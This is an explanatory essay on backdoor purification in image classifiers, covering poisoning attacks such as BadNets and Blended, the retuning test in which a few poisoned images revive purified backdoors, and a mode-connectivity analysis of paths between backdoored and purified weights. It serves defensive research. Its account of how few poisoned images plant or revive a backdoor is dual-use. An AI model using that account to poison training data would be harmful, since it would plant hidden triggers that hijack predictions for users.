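# Why Backdoor Purification Can Be Superficial: Loss Landscapes and Mode Connectivity in Image Classifiers

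## Backdoors, purification and paths between trained networks

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden link between a visual pattern, called the trigger, and a label an attacker has chosen. A backdoored model classifies ordinary images about as well as a clean one, but it gives the attacker's label to almost any image that contains the trigger. Purification changes the model's weights after training, usually with a small amount of clean data, to remove the backdoor. Many methods almost completely stop the model from giving triggered images the attacker's label. Yet brief further training with a few poisoned images often restores the backdoor. One geometric explanation is that purification doesn't move the weights far enough from the backdoored ones. This explanation draws on separate research into the paths that connect one trained network to another.

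### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

A classifier is a function f with many adjustable numbers, its weights W. Training looks for the W that minimizes the sum of L(f(W; xᵢ), yᵢ) over all training images xᵢ and labels yᵢ, where the loss L measures how far the network's prediction is from the given label. Every pair of image and label enters the sum in the same way, whether or not the label is correct. If an attacker adds pictures of many kinds, all with the same small mark and the label "speed limit", then weights that link the mark to that label will lower the loss.

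In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed how well backdoor attacks work. On handwritten digits, their trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and they tested all 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without a backdoor, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits did not receive the attacker's label. On road signs, a yellow square the size of a Post-it note caused 90% of stop signs to be classified as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. A buyer who tests such a model on held-out clean images will find nothing wrong, because none of those images contains the trigger.

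Clean accuracy is a backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary images, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label. The poisoning rate is the fraction of the training set that the attacker altered. Experiments often use a poisoning rate of 5% or 10%, but much lower rates can work. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 images. With a pair of sunglasses as the trigger, 57 poisoned images gave an ASR above 90%.

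Six attacks recur in the research on purification:

- BadNets stamps a small fixed patch onto the image, commonly a 3 × 3 square in the lower right corner.
- Blended, which comes from Chen and colleagues, mixes a pattern k faintly into the whole image x, as αk + (1 − α)x. They used a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise. A small α hides the pattern in the training data, and a larger α at test time makes the attack more reliable.
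- SSBA, the sample-specific attack of Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, uses an encoder network to hide a short text string in each picture. The trigger is invisible noise that differs from image to image.
- WaNet warps the image imperceptibly instead of adding a pattern to it.
- LC, short for label-consistent, leaves every label correct. The attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class.
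- SIG also keeps the original labels. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, give the motive for attacks of this sort: mislabeled images can stand out as outliers.

The most important property of a trigger for a defender is whether it stays the same across images. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) calls the BadNets and Blended triggers universal because one pattern works on any image. SSBA's trigger varies from image to image, so a defender has no single pattern to find.

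### What a purifying defender has

The defender has the trained model and a small set of clean, labeled images, but has no example of the trigger and does not know which label the attacker chose. Other defenses try to keep the backdoor out during the original training, but Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* that these often reduce accuracy and require much more computation. A defender who downloaded the model may also never have had the training data that such defenses need.

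Retraining on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored American road sign classifier on clean Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the old trigger, while a counterpart trained without the backdoor lost only about 2.5 points when the trigger was added. The retraining had not changed the earlier layers, where neurons still fired when the trigger was present.

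Pruning tries to remove such neurons. The defender runs clean images through the network and removes the neurons that stay dormant, suspecting that they serve the trigger. Li and colleagues doubt that clean images and triggers always use separate neurons. They argue that a simple fixed patch may need only a few neurons of its own, but a trigger that changes with every image is more complicated to encode. Some later pruning methods choose the neurons differently.

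Fine-tuning methods keep the neurons and continue training on the clean data, with a change meant to remove the backdoor. For example, they may add a penalty that pushes some of the weights away from their old values, or search for weights around which the loss stays flat.

The remaining family of defenses tries to reconstruct the trigger. In trigger inversion, the defender searches for a pattern that would turn images of any class into one particular class, repeats this for every class, and picks out the class whose pattern looks anomalous. To unlearn the backdoor, the defender then adds the recovered pattern to clean images, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model on them. This directly targets the link between trigger and label, but it relies on an estimate of the trigger. The classic form of the search also assumes that one pattern works on every image, an assumption SSBA was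 designed to violate.

All three families of purification methods do well by the usual measure. Min and colleagues planted BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC backdoors in ResNet-18, a standard network, at a poisoning rate of 5%. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Before purification, the attacks succeeded on 96% to 100% of triggered images. Five purification methods, including at least one from each family, brought every success rate below 6% and reduced clean accuracy by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

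### Weight space and the straight line

A purified model can be described as a point in weight space, which has one dimension for each weight, often millions in total. Every possible setting of the network's weights is a single point in this space. Treating the loss at each point as a height gives a loss landscape, and training moves the network downhill. A loss basin is a connected region of weights in which the loss stays low. The landscape depends on the images as well as the network, so the same weights can have low loss on clean photographs and high loss on triggered photographs with their correct labels.

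The simplest path between two networks with weights W₀ and W₁ is the straight line (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁, with t running from 0 to 1. At t = 0.5, every weight is the average of its values in the two networks. Because networks are nonlinear, averaging their weights is different from averaging their predictions, and the averaged network may be useless even if both originals are excellent.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, supplied the usual definition of an error barrier. Let E(t) be the error of the network at position t. The height of the barrier is

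max E(t) − ½[E(0) + E(1)],

the highest error anywhere on the line minus the mean error of its two ends. They checked 30 evenly spaced positions, and treated a height under 2% as no barrier at all. Two networks with no barrier between them are linearly mode connected.

The formula suits endpoints that are about equally good but needs careful interpretation otherwise. For example, backdoor error, which is one minus the attack success rate, is near 0 for a backdoored model and near 1 for a purified one, so the mean of the endpoints is about one half. The formula then gives a barrier of about one half even if the error rises steadily from one endpoint to the other. On such a line, the location of the rise is more informative than the barrier value.

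### What is known about paths between networks

Until 2018, researchers commonly pictured trained networks as lying in separate valleys of the loss landscape. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights and found high error on the straight line between them, consistent with that picture. For VGG-16, a widely used image network, each endpoint misclassified about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but the error reached 90% in the middle of the line, the same as random guessing among ten classes. They then joined the same endpoints with a curve that had one adjustable bend. To train the bend, they repeatedly picked a random position on the curve, computed the loss there and shifted the bend to lower it. The test error stayed at about 7% along the entire trained curve.

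Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, reached the same result independently, with a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two solutions and adjusted each one to lower its loss, moving it only at right angles to the chain. For deep networks, error along the resulting paths rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes. Their appendix gives slightly higher maxima for ResNets, 0.7 and 2.9. The endpoints were distinct networks, since any two of them shared at most 70% of their mistakes. Draxler and colleagues concluded that good solutions are best seen as points on "a single connected manifold of low loss". Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*,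 later found whole multi-dimensional regions of low loss between independently trained networks, where the earlier work had found only curves.

Some low-loss curve joins almost any two good networks, so we learn almost nothing about how closely two networks are related by finding one. Requiring a straight line with low loss is a much stricter test.

Frankle and colleagues tested how early in training it is settled which region a network will end in. They partly trained a network, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random ordering and distortion of the images. When they made the copies at the very start, the finished networks had a large barrier on the straight line between them in every case but the smallest, a digit classifier. When they made the copies a little later, the barrier vanished, and both copies ended in the same linearly connected region whatever the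 random ordering. This happened after 3% of training for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and 20% for a ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet. Giving the later copies a full-length training run made no difference in the networks where they tried it, so shorter training does not explain the result.

Purification starts from a trained network, and the closest precedent for that is *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020). They fine-tuned ImageNet-trained weights more than once on a new task, such as sorting drawings or reading chest X-rays. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights had no barrier between them, while two models trained on the new task from random weights did, even when both began from the same random weights. The fine-tuned models also stayed closer together in weight space. On one set of photographs, the distance between two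 of them was 193, against 815 for two models trained from random weights, although the difference was much smaller on the X-rays (200 against 255).

Neyshabur and colleagues describe this as staying in one basin. Under their definition, a basin is a convex set, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The loss must be nearly constant across the set, deviating from its mean by at most a small ε on average, and just outside the set it must exceed that mean by at least 2ε. Two basins may therefore be distinct even if a curved low-loss path connects them.

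The finding holds less cleanly in language tasks, where *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights may settle into a few basins instead of one. A model's basin could also indicate how it would generalize to unfamiliar data.

A defender who fine-tunes a backdoored model does much the same thing as Neyshabur and colleagues, but starts from backdoored weights instead of pretrained ones. Their results give some reason to suspect that purified weights stay near their starting point, but only a suspicion, because they measured performance on the task the models were fine-tuned for. The loss along a straight line from the backdoored model to the purified one could be flat for clean images and steep for triggered ones. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) reports that other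 researchers proved that two models with no linear connection are mechanistically dissimilar, meaning roughly that they reach their answers by different means. But a purified model could differ from the backdoored one in that sense and still keep most of what it needs to recognize the trigger, so even a steep line would not settle whether the purification was superficial.

A low attack success rate after purification means only that the network rarely gives the attacker's label when shown the triggered test images. Very different weights can produce that result. The trigger may have left no trace in them, or the network may still detect the trigger but no longer connect it to the attacker's label. Showing that the backdoor has left the weights would require a measurement that distinguishes these cases.

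## How quickly purified classifiers relearn the backdoor

Min and colleagues tested purified models by teaching them the backdoor again. If purification has erased the backdoor, the model should learn it about as slowly as a network that never had one. A few examples should be enough to bring it back if much of it survives in the weights. They call the procedure the Retuning Attack, though its main use is to test how thoroughly a defense has worked.

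### The retuning test

The tester fine-tunes a purified model for five epochs on a small set of mostly clean images. For CIFAR-10, the set has 1,000 images, 2% of the size of the original training set. These include one poisoned image for the Blended trigger, two for LC, five for BadNets and ten for SSBA. The original training set had about 2,500 poisoned images, a poisoning rate of 5%. The clean images protect the model's ordinary accuracy, which would suffer if it trained on the poisoned ones alone. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Min and colleagues used between 10 and 35 poisoned images and a lower learning rate.

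The test changes the model's weights, so the tester needs access to them. An attacker might not need that access, because people often fine-tune purified models further for their own tasks. If an attacker can slip a few poisoned images into the fine-tuning data, the model's owner will retune the model on them.

Any network will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned images, so fast relearning means little without a comparison. Min and colleagues ran the same test on a clean model, trained without poisoned images, and on a backdoored model that had undergone exact purification, an idealized defense in which the defender knows the real trigger. For the purification, they added the trigger to 10% of the defender's clean images, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned the backdoored model on the resulting set for 20 epochs. A real defender could not do this, but the comparison shows whether a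 model that once had a backdoor can resist relearning it at all.

The clean model is also the reason for using so few poisoned images. If a clean model cannot learn a backdoor under these conditions, a purified model that does must have kept something from its earlier training. This reasoning holds only when there are very few poisoned images. Min and colleagues note in their appendix that using ten BadNets images instead of five would significantly raise a clean model's attack success rate, although they don't give a figure. The test therefore works only in a narrow range, with enough poisoned images to revive an old backdoor but too few to plant a new one. That range probably differs between triggers, which would explain why the number of images used does too.

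### Results for five defenses

The five defenses they tested work in different ways:

- ANP prunes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights.
- I-BAU fine-tunes the model on images with small, deliberately misleading changes and correct labels.
- FT-SAM fine-tunes on clean images while searching for weights around which the loss is flat.
- FST resets the final layer and pushes its weights away from their old values during fine-tuning.
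- BTI-DBF estimates the trigger by trigger inversion and unlearns it.

The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, before and after retuning for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 5%. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Exact purification | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
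| ANP | 4.2 → 100 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 1.6 → 100 | 5.8 → 100 | 1.6 → 94.0 | 2.5 → 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 → 100 | 2.0 → 78.9 | 4.8 → 72.2 | 3.1 → 97.9 |
| FST | 0.8 → 100 | 0.8 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 85.5 | 0.4 → 90.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1 → 100 | 0.0 → 99.8 | 2.5 → 68.6 | 2.6 → 100 |

Five BadNets images restored the backdoor completely in all five purified models and had no effect on the clean one. With Blended, a single poisoned image among 1,000 raised the success rate to between 55% and 100% in the purified models, against 8% in the clean model. FST was the only defense that brought every attack's success rate below 1% before retuning, but afterwards the rates were between 86% and 100%. A very low success rate after purification evidently doesn't predict how well a model will resist relearning the backdoor.

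Retuning lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, and in many cases raised it slightly, so the owner of such a model would have trouble noticing the change.

Exact purification stayed below 5% on all four attacks. On Blended, it resisted relearning better than the clean model did. This makes sense because it was trained on correctly labeled images containing that trigger thousands of times over its 20 epochs, while the clean model was trained on none. Exact purification is therefore a good standard for resistance to relearning, but a questionable one for the absence of a backdoor.

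Min and colleagues repeated the test at poisoning rates of 1% and 10%, on two larger networks (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161), and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Their appendix, which includes the results above, covers 111 combinations of one of the five defenses with an attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate. The success rate after retuning was above 50% in 96 of them. It never exceeded 8.1% for a clean model or 6.3% for exact purification. Their own defense, path-aware minimization, also did far better than the five defenses.

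The averages in the main text hide the other 15 combinations. The clearest exception is ANP against Blended at a poisoning rate of 1%, where retuning raised the success rate only from 0.3% to 0.8%, below the 2.8% for a clean model. The trigger alone can't explain this, since the success rate went back above 95% for I-BAU, FST and BTI-DBF in the same setting.

The remaining exceptions are partial. I-BAU against BadNets reached only 17.9% on ResNet-50, but 100% on ResNet-18 and 91% on DenseNet-161. FT-SAM against LC returned to 98% on ResNet-18, but only to 18% on ResNet-50 and 12% on DenseNet-161. Clean models in those settings ended at about 4%, so even these purified models relearned the backdoor more easily than a network that had never seen it.

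Resistance to relearning therefore depends on the network, the trigger and the original poisoning rate as well as the defense. Chance may also play a part. The tables give no spread across the three runs, so an average of 18% could come from three similar models or from one that relearned much of the backdoor and two that barely changed. Only FST was consistent, with an attack success rate above 50% after retuning in every setting.

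### The backdoor existence coefficient

Retuning reveals what remains of a backdoor only through the model's behavior after more training. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) looked for remnants directly in the purified model's activations, the outputs of its neurons. Their backdoor existence coefficient rates a purified model on a scale where a clean model scores 0 and the original backdoored model scores 1.

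Zhu and colleagues start with the neurons most involved in the backdoor, which are those in each layer of the backdoored model whose outputs change most when the trigger is added to an image. They take the neurons at the same positions in the purified model and the clean model, run poisoned images through all three networks, and record these neurons' outputs. They then compare the outputs using centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure that is high when two sets of outputs place the same images close together and the same images far apart. It equals 1 when the outputs are identical.

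A clean network will always resemble a backdoored one to some extent, because both process the same pictures. The coefficient subtracts this background similarity. Let S(P, B) be the similarity between the purified and backdoored models at one layer, and S(C, B) the similarity between the clean and backdoored models. The score for that layer is

[S(P, B) − S(C, B)] / [S(B, B) − S(C, B)],

where S(B, B) is 1, the similarity of the backdoored model to itself. The coefficient is the average of these scores over all layers. Suppose the clean model's similarity to the backdoored one is 0.4 and the purified model's is 0.85. The score is then 0.45/0.6, or 0.75, three quarters of the way from clean to backdoored. The score can also be negative, if the purified model resembles the backdoored one even less than the clean model does.

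Zhu and colleagues studied six defenses and seven attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%. The coefficient often stayed high even when the attack success rate had fallen almost to zero. It was notably high for FST and relatively low for I-BAU, FT-SAM and shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), another defense that trains on deliberately misleading images. The researchers' explanation is that the last three defenses resemble adversarial training, which changes how the network responds to misleading inputs, while FST mainly disrupts activations by resetting layers. When they plotted activations from the last four convolutional layers, the neurons most involved in the backdoor still stood out in the purified model, much as they did in the backdoored one.

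A purified model may score high partly because it was fine-tuned from the backdoored model. It inherits that model's neurons, so a neuron at a given position will usually do a similar job in both. The clean model comes from a separate training run, so its neuron at the same position may do something unrelated. Any network fine-tuned from the backdoored model could therefore look more similar to it than the clean model does, whether or not the backdoor survived. Scoring a model after exact purification would help show how large this effect is.

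Min and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both showed that altered versions of the original trigger can also reactivate purified models without any change to their weights. Altered triggers often work on clean models as well, which weakens the evidence that the backdoor survived. When the attacker could see the weights, the altered triggers of Zhu and colleagues succeeded on average 79% of the time against purified models and 62% of the time against clean ones. On CIFAR-10 with a variant of ResNet-18, the figures were 94% and 85%. For most attacks, purified models with a higher coefficient were easier to reactivate with altered triggers, although each correlation is based on only six defenses.

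The coefficient and the retuning test agree about FST. Resetting the final layer breaks the link between trigger and label, but the earlier layers can still detect the trigger, so retuning only has to rebuild the link. The two measures agree less well for I-BAU. Its coefficient was relatively low, yet at the same poisoning rate of 10%, retuning brought the success rate of ResNet-18 models purified with I-BAU back to between 97% and 100%. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper disagreement on BadNets, where ANP had a much higher coefficient than SAU but a success rate after retuning of 3.6%, against 96.9% for SAU. Evidently, neither similar activations nor fast relearning can be used as a substitute measure for the other.

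### What fast relearning is evidence of

Purified and clean models had the same architecture and went through the same retuning with the same number of poisoned images, so the difference in how fast they learned the backdoor must come from their weights. This does not prove that the purified weights contain a dormant backdoor, meaning a working trigger detector that has only lost its connection to the attacker's label.

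The purified models might instead contain features that make the trigger easy to learn. Training on 2,500 images with a small patch in one corner could leave the early layers more responsive to sharp patterns in that corner, even if no neuron detects the patch itself. Purification could also make a network quicker to learn. FST resets the final layer, and a layer that has had little training since may pick up a new association faster than one trained for 100 epochs. Comparison with the clean model can't rule this out, because that model never went through FST or any other defense. A better control would be a clean model that had gone through the same purification before retuning.

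The same difficulty arises in class unlearning, which aims to remove a classifier's ability to recognize one class. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, point out that retraining a model on labeled examples of the forgotten class may build a new decision region for it, even if little of the old one is left. So they designed a test that retrains the model without real images. They generate random feature vectors as inputs to the final layer, give the forgotten class's label to those the model is least confident about, and retrain only that layer. Then they check whether the model recognizes real images of the class. They also run the test on a model retrained from scratch without the class, and subtract its score.

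This test could recover much of the forgotten class after several unlearning methods. But only some of those methods left the class more recoverable than it was in the model retrained from scratch. For the rest, ordinary features learned from other classes could explain the recovery.

The warning applies to the retuning test, because its poisoned images supply both the trigger and the attacker's label. But the clean models in the backdoor experiments learned almost nothing from these images, so general features that any good classifier has can explain only a small part of the gap between clean and purified models. Most of the gap must come from the earlier poisoning or the purification itself, and comparing against a clean model can't separate their effects. Exact purification helps a little, since it shows that poisoning followed by fine-tuning does not by itself make a model relearn the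 backdoor quickly.

A test gives stronger evidence of a residue if it gives the model no information about what it was supposed to have forgotten. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on image classifiers that had unlearned particular training examples. After unlearning, accuracy on those examples was around 50%. Fine-tuning on only the other training images brought it back to nearly 100%. A model retrained from scratch without the examples stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the recovered information must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

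The equivalent for backdoors would be to retune on clean images only and see whether the trigger starts working again. It may well not, because FT-SAM and FST already consist of fine-tuning on clean images, and they end with low attack success rates. Clean images also contain nothing that would teach the network to link the trigger to the attacker's label again. A negative result would therefore not show whether the network still had the trigger's features.

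Varying the number of poisoned images would also help, since a single count shows only whether a model relearns the backdoor at that count. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models* does so for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text.

The tests in this 2026 work used 10 to 500 poisoned samples. In models purified by two pruning defenses, as few as 50 samples returned the backdoor to a high success rate. The rate rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify, a defense that removes the directions in weight space that the backdoor uses. The tests did not include a clean model for comparison, so 50 samples might have been enough to plant a new backdoor in a model that never had one.

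Passing a relearning test doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone, either. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) describes image classifiers in which existing fine-tuning attacks failed to recover a forgotten class, although images of that class still clustered together in the network's feature space. A different attack, designed to exploit this clustering, recovered the class with only a few examples. Similarly, a model that has undergone exact purification could still detect the trigger but ignore it after 20 epochs of training on correct labels. To find out how exact purification differs from the other defenses, Min and colleagues examined the path between the backdoored and purified weights.

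## What interpolating between backdoored and purified weights shows

Min and colleagues drew a straight line through weight space from a backdoored model to each purified version of it and tested networks along the line. The trigger had almost no effect on any of the purified models. As the weights moved back toward the backdoored model, the attack began to work again by about the halfway point for the ordinary defenses, and much later for exact purification. They concluded that ordinary purification fails to resist relearning because it leaves a model too close to the backdoored weights. The measurements support a weaker conclusion, because they give each network's position as a fraction of the line's length rather than its distance from the backdoored weights.

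### The backdoor-connected path

Min and colleagues call the line (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁ the backdoor-connected path, where W₀ denotes the backdoored weights and W₁ the purified ones. They measured the backdoor error of networks all along this line on triggered test images. The error goes from near 0 at t = 0 to near 1 at t = 1.

As the weights move from purified to backdoored, the attack success rate for the ordinary defenses rises above 20% by about t = 0.5. For exact purification, it stays at or below 2% until t falls to about 0.2, where each weight is 80% backdoored and 20% purified. A fifth of the change that exact purification made was therefore enough to disable the trigger.

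A pruning defense such as ANP sets the weights of some neurons to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Moving from the purified model toward the backdoored one therefore scales those weights back up from zero, and halfway along the path they are at half their original size.

The figures are averages over several attacks, so they don't show whether every backdoor returns at the same point. The appendix plots each attack separately and covers the other networks, datasets and poisoning rates from the retuning test.

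A broken network that put every image in one class other than the attacker's target would have a backdoor error of 1, so Min and colleagues also measured error on clean images along the same lines. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they found almost no barrier in clean error. The networks in between are therefore working classifiers, and the changes in attack success rate along the path come from their response to the trigger.

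Backdoor error stayed high along the line in weight space from each of the other purified models to the exactly purified one. The trigger therefore fails in every network between the FST model and the exactly purified model. Yet the FST model relearns the backdoor from a handful of images while the exactly purified model does not, so sharing a backdoor-free region with a model that resists relearning evidently doesn't make a model resistant.

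### One basin or two?

Min and colleagues interpret the path as evidence that backdoored and purified models "reside in two distinct loss basins". Their own measurements on clean images seem to contradict this, since a straight line of low error is the usual sign that two models share a basin. The conflict disappears once we specify the images and labels, because each choice gives a different loss landscape:

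- On clean images with correct labels, both models have low loss and so does the line between them. They are in one basin.
- On triggered images with the attacker's label, the backdoored model has low loss and the purified model has high loss.
- On triggered images with their correct labels, the purified model has low loss and the backdoored model has high loss.

None of these landscapes shows two separate basins, which would require both models to have low loss on the same data, with higher loss between them. On triggered images, the loss is low at one end of the line between the models and high at the other.

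The "significant error barriers" reported on the path don't help distinguish one path from another. Frankle and colleagues define the barrier as the highest error on the path minus the mean error of its two ends. When the backdoor error is 0 at the backdoored end and 1 at the purified end, the highest error is always 1 and the mean is always 0.5. The barrier is therefore exactly 0.5, whether the path is straight or curved and whether the error rises early or late.

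The measured endpoints give almost the same result. For BadNets on ResNet-18, the barrier must lie between 0.495 and 0.505 for both FST and exact purification, even though only the FST model relearned the backdoor. This kind of barrier shows only that purification lowered the attack success rate.

*Model Merging* (2026) defines a loss barrier only for paths whose two ends have roughly equal loss. Backdoored and purified models have roughly equal loss on clean images but not on triggered ones.

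A different formula suits unequal endpoints better. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) defines a barrier as the largest rise above a straight ramp between the two endpoint losses:

max { E(t) − [(1 − t)E(0) + tE(1)] }.

With endpoint errors of 0 and 1, the part in square brackets is t. If backdoor error rises linearly, there is no barrier. If the backdoor switches off abruptly at some position t\*, the largest excess comes just after the switch and equals 1 − t\*. A switch at 0.45 gives a barrier of 0.55, and a switch at 0.2 gives 0.8. This version distinguishes exact purification from the other defenses, but only because it depends on where along the line the error rises, which the shape of the curve already shows.

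The backdoored and purified models are better pictured in a single wide valley of low clean loss than in two separate basins. A boundary across the valley floor separates weights for which the trigger works from weights for which it fails. Every successful purification method moves the model across this boundary, and the risk of relearning depends on how easily training on a few poisoned images can move it back.

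### A fraction of the way is not a distance

Min and colleagues write that ordinary purified models are "still close to the backdoored model along the backdoor-connected path". The path measurements can't show this, because t is the distance along the line as a fraction of its length, and each purified model has its own line.

Suppose the backdoor stops working at distance d along the path from the backdoored weights to a purified model, and the purified model lies at distance D. The switch then appears at t = d/D, so a smaller t can come from a larger D or a smaller d. The following invented figures, in arbitrary units, show how different these cases can be.

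| Purified model | d | D | Switch at t = d/D | Way back, D − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purification | 4 | 9 | 0.44 | 5 |
| Moved further | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | 16 |
| Moved equally far, in a more effective direction | 1.8 | 9 | 0.20 | 7.2 |
| Moved less, in a still more effective direction | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 4 |

The curves for the last three models would all switch at the same point and look much like the curve for exact purification. Only one of these models moved further from the backdoored weights than the ordinarily purified model did. The model in the bottom row is closer than the ordinarily purified model to both the backdoored weights and the boundary.

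Min and colleagues' preferred explanation corresponds to the second row, but the third and fourth rows are just as plausible. Exact purification trains directly on images with the real trigger, so a larger share of the change in weights may go toward disabling the trigger, and the backdoor would then fail after a shorter distance. They report the fractions but not the distances, so their results don't distinguish these cases.

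D may vary too much between purification methods to be treated as constant. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned networks from the same ImageNet-trained weights and found that the distance they moved ranged from 157 for clip art to 237 for chest X-rays. Purification methods differ in their losses and learning rates as well as their data, and some of them prune instead of fine-tuning.

Even D − d is a limited guide to relearning, because it measures the way back along one particular line, which retuning need not follow. The gradient from a few poisoned images may point elsewhere, toward much nearer weights with a working backdoor. D − d is therefore only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest such weights, and a working backdoor may be close by even when D − d is large.

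### Linear connections and shared mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) studied whether low-loss paths can connect networks that rely on different features of an image. For instance, one network may recognize ships by their shape and another by the water around them.

Their definition of a mechanism is based on invariance. It assumes that each image results from independent attributes, such as the object's shape, the background and the presence of a mark. An intervention changes one attribute and leaves the others alone. A network is invariant to an intervention if the intervention does not change its loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions.

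Lubana and colleagues' central claim is that two networks with low loss on the same data must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight line of low loss connects them, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering the neurons. They derive this for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data and support it with experiments on larger networks. They call it a conjecture, although *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* describes such a result as proved. The language-task results in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* add some support.

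In one experiment that closely resembles a backdoor, Lubana and colleagues added a 3 × 3 box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that depended on the label, so that a network could identify the class from the box's position alone. They trained networks on these images, then fine-tuned them on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original on images with boxes and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned one became invariant to the box.

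This was hard to detect from clean accuracy. In one test, the researchers trained a network on images, 60% of which had boxes, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. It reached 75.7% accuracy on images without boxes. But when they kept the box and replaced the picture behind it with a random one, the network still predicted the class the box indicated 83.4% of the time.

They then tried to create a barrier on purpose. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, trains on clean images while raising the loss on boxed images at random points along the line to the original network. It also brings the network's internal representations of images with and without boxes closer together. In the same test, this lowered the 83.4% to 8.8%, about what guessing among ten classes would give, and accuracy on images without boxes was 74.1%. Both additions were important because the barrier made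 the mechanism different, and matching the representations helped ensure that the new mechanism ignored the box. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use this method directly, because it requires examples that contain the feature to be removed.

Unlike the fine-tuned networks in this experiment, purified models have already stopped responding to the trigger. Adding the trigger changes a backdoored model's predictions but hardly affects a purified model's, so the two are mechanistically dissimilar by the definition above. But this is true for every purification method with a low attack success rate, including those whose models relearn the backdoor almost immediately.

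Backdoored and purified models are dissimilar, yet linearly connected on clean images. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, which doesn't cover the mechanisms of connected networks. However, Lubana and colleagues describe connected but dissimilar pairs as exceptional and mainly theoretical, while purification seems to produce them routinely. This is probably because clean images never contain the trigger, so loss on these images hardly constrains how a network responds to it. The loss can therefore stay low all along the line between the two models while the response to the trigger changes completely.

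Mechanistic connectivity, a stricter notion from the same work, describes the situation better than separate basins do. Two networks are mechanistically connected along a path if both have low loss on the original images and on every altered version, and the path has no barrier on any of them. Backdoored and purified models are connected on clean data, but not mechanistically, because the backdoored model has high loss on triggered images with correct labels.

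### Distance and relearning in unlearned classifiers

The most direct test of these ideas comes from machine unlearning. *From Dormant to Deleted*, the study that restored forgotten images by fine-tuning on other images, also examined whether weight distance and linear connectivity predict how easily a model relearns.

The main experiments applied twelve unlearning methods to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers chose 500 unusual images to be forgotten, because a network that had never seen a typical airplane would classify it correctly anyway, which would make forgetting impossible to measure. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model on the remaining training images plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten ones, then measured accuracy on forgotten images they had held back.

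Distance here means the Euclidean distance between the original and unlearned weights. It was small for the methods whose networks relearned most easily, including SCRUB, which trains a network to disagree with its old predictions on the images it should forget. Methods that penalize large weights moved the network further and made relearning harder.

Linear interpolation between the original and unlearned weights gave similar results. Siddiqui and colleagues found no barrier for SCRUB, but found one for the methods that showed some resistance. They also found a barrier between the original model and one retrained from scratch without the forgotten images.

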